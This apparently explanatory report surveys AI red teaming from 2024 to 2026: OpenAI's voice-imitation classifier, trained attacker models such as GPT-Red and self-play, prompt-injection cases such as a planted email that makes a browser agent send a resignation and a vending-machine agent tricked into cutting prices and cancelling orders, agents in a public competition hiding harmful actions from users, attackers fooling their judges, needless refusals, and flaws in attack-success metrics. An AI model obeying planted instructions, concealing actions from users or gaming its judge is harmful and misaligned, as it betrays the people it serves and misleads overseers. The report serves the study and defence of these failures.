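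OpenAI responded to the voice imitation with a rule that the model should speak only in one of the preset voices the company had made with actors. This dealt with both a fraud risk, since a criminal might use an imitated voice to deceive someone's family or bank, and a product fault, since users expect the assistant to keep its own voice. The rule is much easier to test than a ban on impersonation, because software only has to check whether the voice matches the approved one, without determining whose voice the model is copying or why.

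OpenAI trained the model on examples of ideal answers in the approved voice. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and cuts off the answer if the voice no longer matches.

To test the classifier, the company used clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the user's message, and a variety of human recordings. It reported two results:

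| Language of conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of real problems that a classifier catches, so a recall of 1.0 means that it missed none of the wrong voices in the test. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, which matters because a mistaken alarm ends a conversation in which nothing was wrong. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about 4 of every 100 alarms were mistaken in English and about 5 of every 100 in other languages.

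OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. The result is good, but the claim of 100 per cent covers only "meaningful" deviations in the company's own test, so it depends on what OpenAI counted as meaningful. The precision figures also depend on how common wrong voices were in the test. If they are much rarer in everyday use, a larger share of alarms will be false. The classifier achieved the perfect recall, but the card still lists unintentional voice imitation as a weakness of the model, so the protection depends on the classifier running whenever the model speaks.

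### Comparing the early model with the released one

For some other risks, OpenAI ran the same test on an early version of GPT-4o and on the version it deployed.

| Behaviour | Early version | Deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker from their voice | 83% | 98% |
| Identifies the speaker of a famous quotation when asked | 70% | 83% |
| Handles questions about a speaker's traits correctly | 60% | 84% |

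The first two measures are useful as a pair, because a model that refused every question about who was speaking would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. GPT-4o improved on both, so it had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart. But it still failed on about one in six famous quotations and gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions about traits.

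OpenAI also reused older tests. For GPT-4V, it turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether the model would follow instructions in an image that it would refuse as text. It also replaced words in harmful requests with pictures. For GPT-4o, it used speech software to read existing written tests aloud, which let it repeat a large number of them without recording people.

The results suggested that the model's training to refuse written requests carried over to speech. However, OpenAI published two sets of figures under the same date:

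| Measure | PDF, text | PDF, speech | Web page, text | Web page, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were not unsafe | 95% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Answers that were not needless refusals | 81% | 82% | 89% | 91% |

Speech and text are within two points of each other in both documents, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But the documents give very different impressions of how often the model failed, since 7% of spoken answers are unsafe in the PDF and none are on the web page.

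Synthetic speech is also easier to understand than much of what people say to their phones. OpenAI tested the model with 27 human voices from many countries and found no significant drop in ability and no variation in safety behaviour. It warned that these tests did not cover background noise, people talking over one another or differences in intonation.

### What remained at release

OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safeguards worked less well when the recording was poor, when there was background noise or an echo, and when someone interrupted the model. The system card lists this finding among risks with few or unfinished safeguards and gives no figure for it. Red teaming had identified a weakness that the main automated tests were badly suited to measure because they used clean synthetic speech.

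Testers could also get GPT-4o to repeat false claims and make up conspiracy theories. GPT models already did this in writing, but the testers worried that an emotional voice would make the claims more convincing. A separate study of more than 3,800 people measured how much political messages changed their opinions. Audio clips by GPT-4o had 78 per cent of the effect of clips by people, and conversations with it had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. These results are somewhat reassuring about political persuasion, but the study did not test conspiracy theories.

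Some of the other remaining problems affected people who weren't misusing the model. It sometimes spoke non-English languages with a foreign accent, and the voice classifier was more likely to end conversations in those languages by mistake. To avoid reproducing copyrighted music, OpenAI told the model not to sing during the first limited trial of the voice feature. A few testers and staff also said things that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI judged these cases harmless but said it needed to study the effects over a longer period.

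OpenAI was still red teaming the API version of GPT-4o when it published the model's system card in August 2024. Other companies would build their own products with that version, so tests of the ChatGPT app could not show how the model would behave in all of them.

### Costs, stale results and harm to testers

Ahmad and colleagues write that this kind of red teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that smaller organisations may be unable to do it on a large scale. Reusing the findings spreads that time and money over many versions of a model. But models keep changing after a campaign ends, so a risk that seemed small during testing may grow, and an old failure may disappear. A repeatable test solves only part of this problem. It will detect when an old failure returns, but a model may pass easily because its developer has fixed the particular weaknesses the test covers.

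Red teaming can also harm testers psychologically and make them less productive, because they have to think like attackers and read or look at disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. These testers may be best able to recognise an insult or a stereotype aimed at their own community, so involving them can improve the test but also increase the harm. The white paper recommends mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent. Automated tests reduce the number of harmful answers people have to read, though someone still has to check whether the automated judge is right.

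Successful red teaming also produces dangerous information. Both developers and attackers could use a set of jailbreaks that still work. OpenAI recommends strict control over who can see such material and careful disclosure of what testers find. However, outsiders cannot properly check a test score if they cannot see the questions.

Some testers also have research or business interests of their own, and early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage. Testers with enough expertise are becoming harder to find, because as models improve, a tester needs to know more to judge whether an answer about biology, for example, is dangerous or merely sounds dangerous. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) expresses optimism that more powerful models can help find mistakes on a larger scale, and OpenAI was already training models to write attacks. People would still have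 to decide what those models should look for and which results mattered.

### Whether OpenAI still works this way

OpenAI applied the same approach to o1 in 2024. Its outside testers tried jailbreaks and requests for help planning real attacks, and examined how the models handled natural science and AI research. The company used the process again the following year for GPT-4o's image generator, as described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Staff tested that system first and used the results to guide vetted outsiders, some of them from Scale AI, which supplies testing and training data. OpenAI then turned thousands of the outsiders' conversations into automated tests and ran its safeguards against them, measuring how often the system avoided forbidden output and how often it avoided unjustified refusals (OpenAI, 2025).

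Later cards for image generators still report automated tests, but it is less clear whether those tests draw on outside testers' work. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI designed difficult prompts to produce forbidden images, and may have drawn on testers' attacks to write them. It also gave less weight than before to whether a request fitted a forbidden category and more to whether a harmful image was likely to result. The DALL-E 3 test of 2023 had assessed only the wording of the prompt. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted the results into safe images, unsafe images that its filters blocked and unsafe images that would have reached the user.

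## Models trained to attack other models, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, OpenAI published a method for training a model to invent attacks, on the same day as its white paper on outside testers. By July 2026, the company was using about as much computing power on one such model as on the reinforcement learning for its recent chat models.

### Why developers automated the attacks

A red-teaming campaign with outside experts can take months, and it produces too few attacks to train a model on. The *GPT-Red* paper, which describes OpenAI's most powerful attacker model, explains that a model trained on a small collection of attacks may learn to resist only those and remain vulnerable to others. OpenAI's newest models also scored too highly on the usual robustness tests for the tests to show further improvement.

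Conversations with early chatbots contained only the words of the user and the model, but assistants that browse the web, open email and run software also read text written by strangers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an assistant to find an apartment. A landlord has planted an instruction in one listing, and the assistant recommends that apartment whether or not it suits the user.

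A filter for harmful text would not flag the apartment recommendation. It is an integrity failure because the assistant obeyed someone who had no right to instruct it. To detect this, a tester has to know what the user asked for and check both what the assistant wrote and what it did. OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and text returned by tools ranks last.

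OpenAI, like Purpura and colleagues, distinguishes between *indirect* prompt injections, which are planted instructions, and *direct* ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. For example, a user might try to get a shop's AI assistant to reveal a code it was told to keep secret. OpenAI's best-known claim about GPT-Red concerns direct injections.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

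Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on whether an attack works, repeating a successful attack earns the full reward every time, while trying a new idea will probably earn nothing. The attacking model therefore settles on one kind of attack, as DeepMind's did in 2022 with its questions about being invisible. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes the same problem and proposes withholding the reward for any attack the model has already found.

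In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first had a language model write a long, varied list of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them. For jailbreaks, they converted thousands of hostile messages that Anthropic had collected from people into goals. For indirect injections, they had GPT-4 Turbo invent goals, such as making the assistant include a certain phrase or answer in a certain style.

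Each goal had its own test of success. If the goal was to make the assistant urge the user to exercise, a judging model read the reply and answered "Does this text urge daily exercise?" The attacker's reward was the probability the judge gave to "yes". These separate tests made it possible to train on indirect injections, for which no general judge exists, since the same reply may be right for one user and the result of an attack on another. For jailbreaks, the researchers averaged this score with one from OpenAI's general filter for harmful content.

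The attacker then made several attempts at each goal in a row, and could see its earlier attempts. From the second attempt on, its reward was roughly

*R* = *S* × *D* × *L*

where *S* measures success, *D* measures how much the attack differs from earlier ones, and *L* falls from 1 to 0.5 as an attack gets longer. Without *L*, the attacker could make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text. To calculate *D*, software converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the earlier attack that is most similar, and subtracts that similarity from 1. Suppose a near copy of an old attack has a similarity of 0.95 and succeeds with a score of 0.95. Its reward is about 0.05. A fresh attack with a similarity of 0.4 and a success score of only 0.7 earns 0.42. Because the terms multiply, the attacker can't make up for a lack of variety with more success.

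The full version of the method first removed the part of the numbers that represented the goal, so that *D* compared only style and tactics. Otherwise an attacker could use the same satirical article format for every crime and still appear varied.

### What the 2024 attacker achieved

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. They started from a model without safety training because a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. The table gives the results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts at each goal. On both measures of variety, a set of nearly identical attacks scores close to 0.

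| How the researchers produced the attacks | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An earlier method that penalised repetition | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| A separate reward for each goal | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, with rewards for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
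| The same, comparing style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but its attacks were much more varied. On indirect injections, which were harder, prompting alone succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the trained attackers between 32 and 42 per cent.

However, the jailbreak success rates come from the general harm filter, which overstates how often attacks achieved their specific goals. When the researchers checked whether each attack had achieved its assigned goal, the rate was 3 per cent for the attackers that made several attempts in a row and 15 per cent for the simpler version with a reward for each goal. The attackers had mostly learned to get something harmful out of GPT-4 Turbo while ignoring the details of the request. Results also varied widely between training runs. An attacker can also earn its reward by fooling the judge instead of the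 target, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem for the field.

### Attacking a browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent mode can click, type and navigate for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker against this agent.

OpenAI's attacker model wrote a prompt injection and tested it in a simulator, which ran the browser agent on the injection and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the injection, and could repeat the process several times before submitting a final version. It had an advantage over real criminals because OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders.

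In one published example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI reports that other attacks steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some used strategies its human testers had not found.

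OpenAI trained a new checkpoint of the agent on the attacks that worked and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records of those attacks to improve the monitoring and instructions around the model. It published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the browser became. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like fraud, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It advised people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it narrow tasks.

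### One round of self-play

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced on 15 July 2026, extends this method to many kinds of assistant. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, with the attacker and the models it attacks learning at the same time.

OpenAI took ordinary tasks it already used to train its assistants and gave the attacker control of one small part of each. Suppose the task is to summarise a user's morning email, and the attacker controls the text of one message. A round then goes as follows:

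1. Software picks the task and one of the defenders.
2. It tells the attacker which email it controls and what to achieve, such as getting the assistant to send a private file to an outside address. The file and the address are simulated.
3. The attacker drafts a message, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. When it is satisfied, it submits a final version. The trial runs don't count.
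4. Automated checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The software puts the final message in the inbox, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the file goes out. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the summary.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

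The defender's reward depends on the summary so that it can't win by refusing to open any email. The rule in step 4 is necessary because an attacker that could rewrite the user's own request would always win, and the defender would learn nothing.

The rehearsal in step 3 measurably helps the attacker. In a separate OpenAI experiment, an attacker that could revise its attack after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

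OpenAI also included jailbreaks, and a judge scored how close the defender's reply came to the most harmful answer possible. It rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate it, since the user would learn nothing new from the answer.

### Keeping the attacker from settling on one trick

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as plain reinforcement learning had in 2024. Beutel and colleagues had addressed this by rewarding variety. OpenAI now used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. It tested this by training an early attacker against nine fixed models and then trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in the particular model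 it was attacking.

Training the defenders alongside the attacker also improved the attacker. In a smaller trial, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender became good at beating that model but worse at beating others.

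Some of what the attackers learned was of little use. In one task, the developer's instructions banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic judge counted the Chinese characters as a violation. OpenAI describes such tricks as common. Beutel and colleagues had warned of this problem, in which the attacker fools the judge.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, its next public model. OpenAI sorted one set of these attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. The company does not release GPT-Red, because anyone who had it could use it to attack other people's assistants.

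### GPT-Red and human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025. According to the company's *GPT-Red* announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, and human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI had not used these scenarios to train GPT-Red.

Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test attacks first. GPT-Red's lead therefore comes only partly from its special training and partly from testing. The competitors could also test an attack before submitting it, but they chose which scenarios to work on and how long to spend, so their average does not measure what a determined expert could do. People also designed the scenarios and set the goals. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that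 humans may think of situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also manipulated a real system, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had put in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In the published attack, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator.

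In another exercise, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding assistant in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that human testers will continue to cover conversations and images. It also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who called the results very promising but thought human expertise remained critical.

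### The claim of six times fewer failures

OpenAI's main claim for this work is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed one-sixth as often on the company's "hardest direct prompt injection benchmark" as its best public model from four months earlier.

The announcement does not name the earlier model. The Hacker News identified it as GPT-5.5 but did not say how it knew. OpenAI did not give the two failure rates behind the claim. A sixfold improvement could be a fall from 30 per cent to 5 or from 0.3 per cent to 0.05, and the second would matter much less to a user who meets few attacks.

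The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had been using earlier versions of its attacker to train public models since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, so the baseline model had probably had some of the same training. The benchmark covers only direct injections, so the sixfold figure doesn't measure resistance to the planted emails and web pages that OpenAI gives as a main reason for the project.

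OpenAI published other results that are more informative:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Failed on 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red attacking the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| People's attacks from the competition | Resisted all, after OpenAI discounted one marking error |
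| Indirect attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

The improvement over GPT-5.1 is very large, and OpenAI states that it did not reduce ordinary abilities or increase refusals. But on unfamiliar material, shown in the last row, GPT-5.6 still failed at least one time in ten, and nearly half the time on some of it. OpenAI notes that marking errors account for some of these failures.

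OpenAI built the attacker, GPT-Red, the defender, GPT-5.6, and most of the tests. Because GPT-5.6 trained against GPT-Red, it may have learned to recognise the way GPT-Red writes. The material kept out of training was meant to detect this, but GPT-Red wrote many of those attacks too. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so it could not adapt to GPT-5.6 during training. In OpenAI's self-play experiments, attackers recovered after a defender improved. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would therefore be a harder test, and OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers.

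### What public competitions found

Competitions provide evidence from attackers the developer did not train or choose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one that ran for a month in March and April 2025. Gray Swan AI, a security company, gave 22 models simulated tools and wrote 44 scenarios, each with a rule that contestants tried to make the model break. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges marked the results, and staff of the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals.

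Contestants broke the rules more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly. The organisers calculated success rates by user session, in which a contestant might make many attempts:

| What the contestants tried to cause | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
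| All kinds | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted text was nearly five times as effective as a message from the user, and almost nine times as effective at getting an agent to do something forbidden. This is another reason not to overinterpret an improvement on direct injections alone.

Zou and colleagues also tried attacks from the competition that had worked on one model against other models, and found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A group of defenders drawn from OpenAI's own models may therefore share blind spots, even if the group is large. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

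A common strategy among the contestants was to plant text that resembled the model's private reasoning, so that the model would mistake a bad decision for one it had already made. OpenAI later described this as a new class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. GPT-Red may well have found it without help, but people were already using it in spring 2025.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition from which OpenAI borrowed its scenarios. This competition covered only indirect injections. In most of its 41 scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and, as an added condition, show no sign of it in its final reply to the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email about a contract as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Software checked the action,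 and a language model judged whether the reply revealed the attack.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are not comparable with those from the first competition, which counted sessions and did not require concealment. They also do not measure how often users encounter successful attacks, because the contestants could see the conversation before the agent reached their text and knew which action to cause, while a real attacker would usually have to guess.

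Neither competition was fully independent of the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors of the first, and staff from both companies helped write the paper on the second. Still, the attackers were members of the public, and the organisers hid the models' names from them, so they could not favour or avoid a particular company.

### Adaptive attacks and fixed tests

Dziemian and colleagues warn that researchers have adapted their attacks to break defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. In *CART* (September 2026), Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured the effect of adaptation by comparing replaying a fixed set of test prompts with using a system that decides what to try next from each result. As in other automated red teaming, models act as attacker, target and judge, but none of them is trained further.

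The system has to divide a limited number of tests among 12 kinds of risk. For each kind, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution with parameters *f* + 1 and *n* − *f* + 1, where *n* is the number of tests already run and *f* is the number that exposed a failure. It then tests the kind with the highest draw. If three of four tests exposed a failure, the draw averages 0.67. For an untested kind, the draw can be anything from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so the system may still choose it. After 20 passes in a row, the average is less than 0.05, and the system rarely tests that kind again.

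Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The adaptive system found more failures than replaying the fixed prompts did in every model where they could compare the two. The gap was largest for agents with simulated tools, where the fixed prompts found almost no failures and adaptive testing found a substantial number in every model. The failures included invented facts, needless refusals and security breaches.

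The failure rate depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. In one experiment, seven models each took a turn as attacker and as judge against the same target, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Fixed prompts exposed failures in 0 to 5.5 per cent of tests, depending on the judge. Averaged over the seven judges, the rate was 12.7 per cent when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the attacks and 57.8 per cent when GPT-5.5 did. With GPT-5.5 attacking, the rate ranged from 27.7 per cent with Claude as the judge to 77.0 per cent with Gemini. Because the judge's verdicts also guided the next attack, this range reflects differences in the attacks as well as in the judges' strictness.

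These rates come from a search designed to return to weak spots, so they overstate how often a model fails in general. Zhang and colleagues did not report confidence intervals, and they ran each pairing of attacker and judge only once.

Neither CART nor the two competitions tested GPT-5.6, so their results can't confirm or refute the sixfold claim. But CART's results do affect how much weight to give one of GPT-5.6's best scores. GPT-5.6 had no confirmed failures against human attacks, but these were a fixed set that people had written for older models. Agents in CART's experiments also did very well against fixed attacks, then failed when the attacks changed in response to the agents' behavior.

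## What red-team results measure

By 2024, AI companies were citing red teaming as evidence that their products were safe, and the US government had written it into policy. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed what the practice had achieved and concluded that treating it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

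### Six exercises and 104 papers

The review covered six exercises: the tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two Anthropic exercises, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published specific examples of what went wrong for only three exercises, and only Anthropic released a full set of attacks. No organiser gave the full cost. Companies often didn't say how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were adequate.

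Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicts of interest may explain part of this. A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, and outside testers who would recommend it usually have no power to enforce it. Six cases are weak evidence about the whole industry, though, because the researchers could only study publicly reported exercises.

They also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk each tested. Sixty-nine dealt only with risks that people may reasonably disagree about, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 dealt only with harms that are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. The researchers thought this balance was wrong, partly because training a model to avoid debatable content can make it refuse harmless requests.

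As a remedy, they proposed a list of questions for organisers to answer. Before an exercise, organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, which threat they are testing for, how much risk they would accept and who is on the team. During it, they should record the testers' instructions, time, computing power and access. Afterwards, they should say who will see the results, who will fix the problems and how anyone will know whether the fixes worked.

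Defenders of red teaming can reply that it was never meant to certify a system as safe. The review cites Wood and Duggan (2000), who wrote that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may make people share less about their weaknesses. Feffer and colleagues also found that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call such tests "necessary but perhaps insufficient". These points support using red teaming to find flaws, since a single harmful answer proves that a flaw exists, but they don't justify a company presenting a low attack success rate as proof of safety, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place.

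### How instructions change the result

In November 2026, some of the same researchers measured the effect of one item in their question bank, the instructions (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some gave no indication of what counted as harm, and others listed categories of harm with definitions.

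The researchers then took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. They used a language model to rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological), at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle version named loss of life, and the narrowest named instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions (5 × 3 × 3).

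An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 trials. It revised each attack in response to the target's replies. Another model scored the final replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Faulty responses made some trials unusable, which left 20,812 results.

| What varied in the instructions | Attack success rate |
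|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% for a broad area, 16.1% for part of it, 17.3% for one specific harm |
| Length | 18.0% when short, 14.9% when medium, 19.2% when long |
| Worked examples | 21.7% with them, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with them, 18.7% without |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For physical harm, the attack success rate fell from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent as the instructions became more specific, while for psychological harm it fell and then rose to 22.7 per cent. Against the largest target, GLM-5.2, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when they aimed at physical harm in general, and 5.3 per cent when they aimed at a specific physical harm. Developers train models to refuse notorious requests, so a model may look safer when organisers ask testers for a famous poison than when they ask for anything dangerous.

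The finding on examples and definitions is less secure. The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may prompt a refusal. But the presence or absence of examples and definitions was fixed in each of the five original texts, so some other difference between those texts could be responsible. The experiment also used no human testers. The main patterns reappeared when a more capable commercial model served as the attacker or the target.

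Feffer and colleagues found that changing the area of harm typically multiplied the odds of a successful attack by 1.24, and changing the target model multiplied them by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 15 per cent, those changes would raise the rate to about 18 and 19 per cent respectively. Instructions and target together explained only about a tenth of the variation in which attacks worked. The researchers' conclusion that a success rate cannot be interpreted without the instructions behind it is therefore a little strong, but different instructions could create or hide a gap of a few points, which may be all that separates two models. Where the exact wording of the instructions is too dangerous to publish, they recommend at least describing its length, subject, examples and definitions.

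### What counts as a successful attack

Anthropic's human raters often disagreed in 2022 about whether an attack had worked, and automated judges disagree too. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the software that judged the answers.

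To see how much the choice of judge matters, the researchers had eight automated judges assess the same answers. They put 520 harmful requests to each of two small Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, using an attack that adds computer-generated text to the request. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. The judges' success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was easier to attack:

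| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 answers from Llama-3 that the researcher had counted as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's filter flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers that the researcher had not counted, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The filter checks only the answer, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous on its own.

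Other disagreements came from different ideas of harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as a parody. A judge that scores whether the model complied may count such an answer as a success, while one that scores whether the answer could hurt anybody may not. Zhuo and colleagues counted any answer as a success in their jailbreak test of ChatGPT.

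Even with a single judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as a success. When a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3 per cent counting only 5s.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and 918 of those were clear failures for the attacker. The judges split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher had identified, so they disagreed most about the answers that determine the success rate.

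Large differences remained when the judge changed. In a second attack, the researchers altered the models internally to suppress refusals, and every judge gave this a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the added text. The models were old and small, and only one person labelled the answers, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast. A gap of 60 points between two attacks is probably real, but a gap of three points between two models may come from the judge. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the judge's instructions and cutoff, check its verdicts against some human labels and report results from more than one judge.

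### Refusal rates and longer conversations

Developers face the same problems when they test their own models. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. The company criticised the common shortcuts of counting refusals and testing with a single message.

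A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but fail a suicidal person who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes Anthropic's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when a user is in crisis. The company recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A refusal rate also gives no information about the content of the other answers, which could be vague warnings or complete instructions. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own data.

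People often get harmful help a little at a time, so tests that use single messages can miss it. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. An AI judge has to spot that reply, and Anthropic cautions that a judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning.

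*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of chatbots that act as companions, measures the effect of conversation length directly. It generates 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and calculates a separate success rate for each length. The model playing the user was given the weakness to target, but the companion model received only its character description and the conversation.

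Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19 and 64.91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over longer conversations between 7.89 and 88.30 per cent. According to Cisco, the two kinds of test ranked the models differently, so a buyer who relied on single-message results could choose the wrong model. Cisco sells security products and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its results fit Anthropic's argument.

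Some of that increase occurs simply because longer conversations have more turns. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, and one bad reply fails the conversation, it will fail almost 10 per cent of five-turn conversations even if the user's persistence has no effect. To show that gradual persuasion works, researchers must find that the chance of a bad reply rises from turn to turn, as DeepMind did with its Gopher chatbot in 2022.

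### Models that recognise a test

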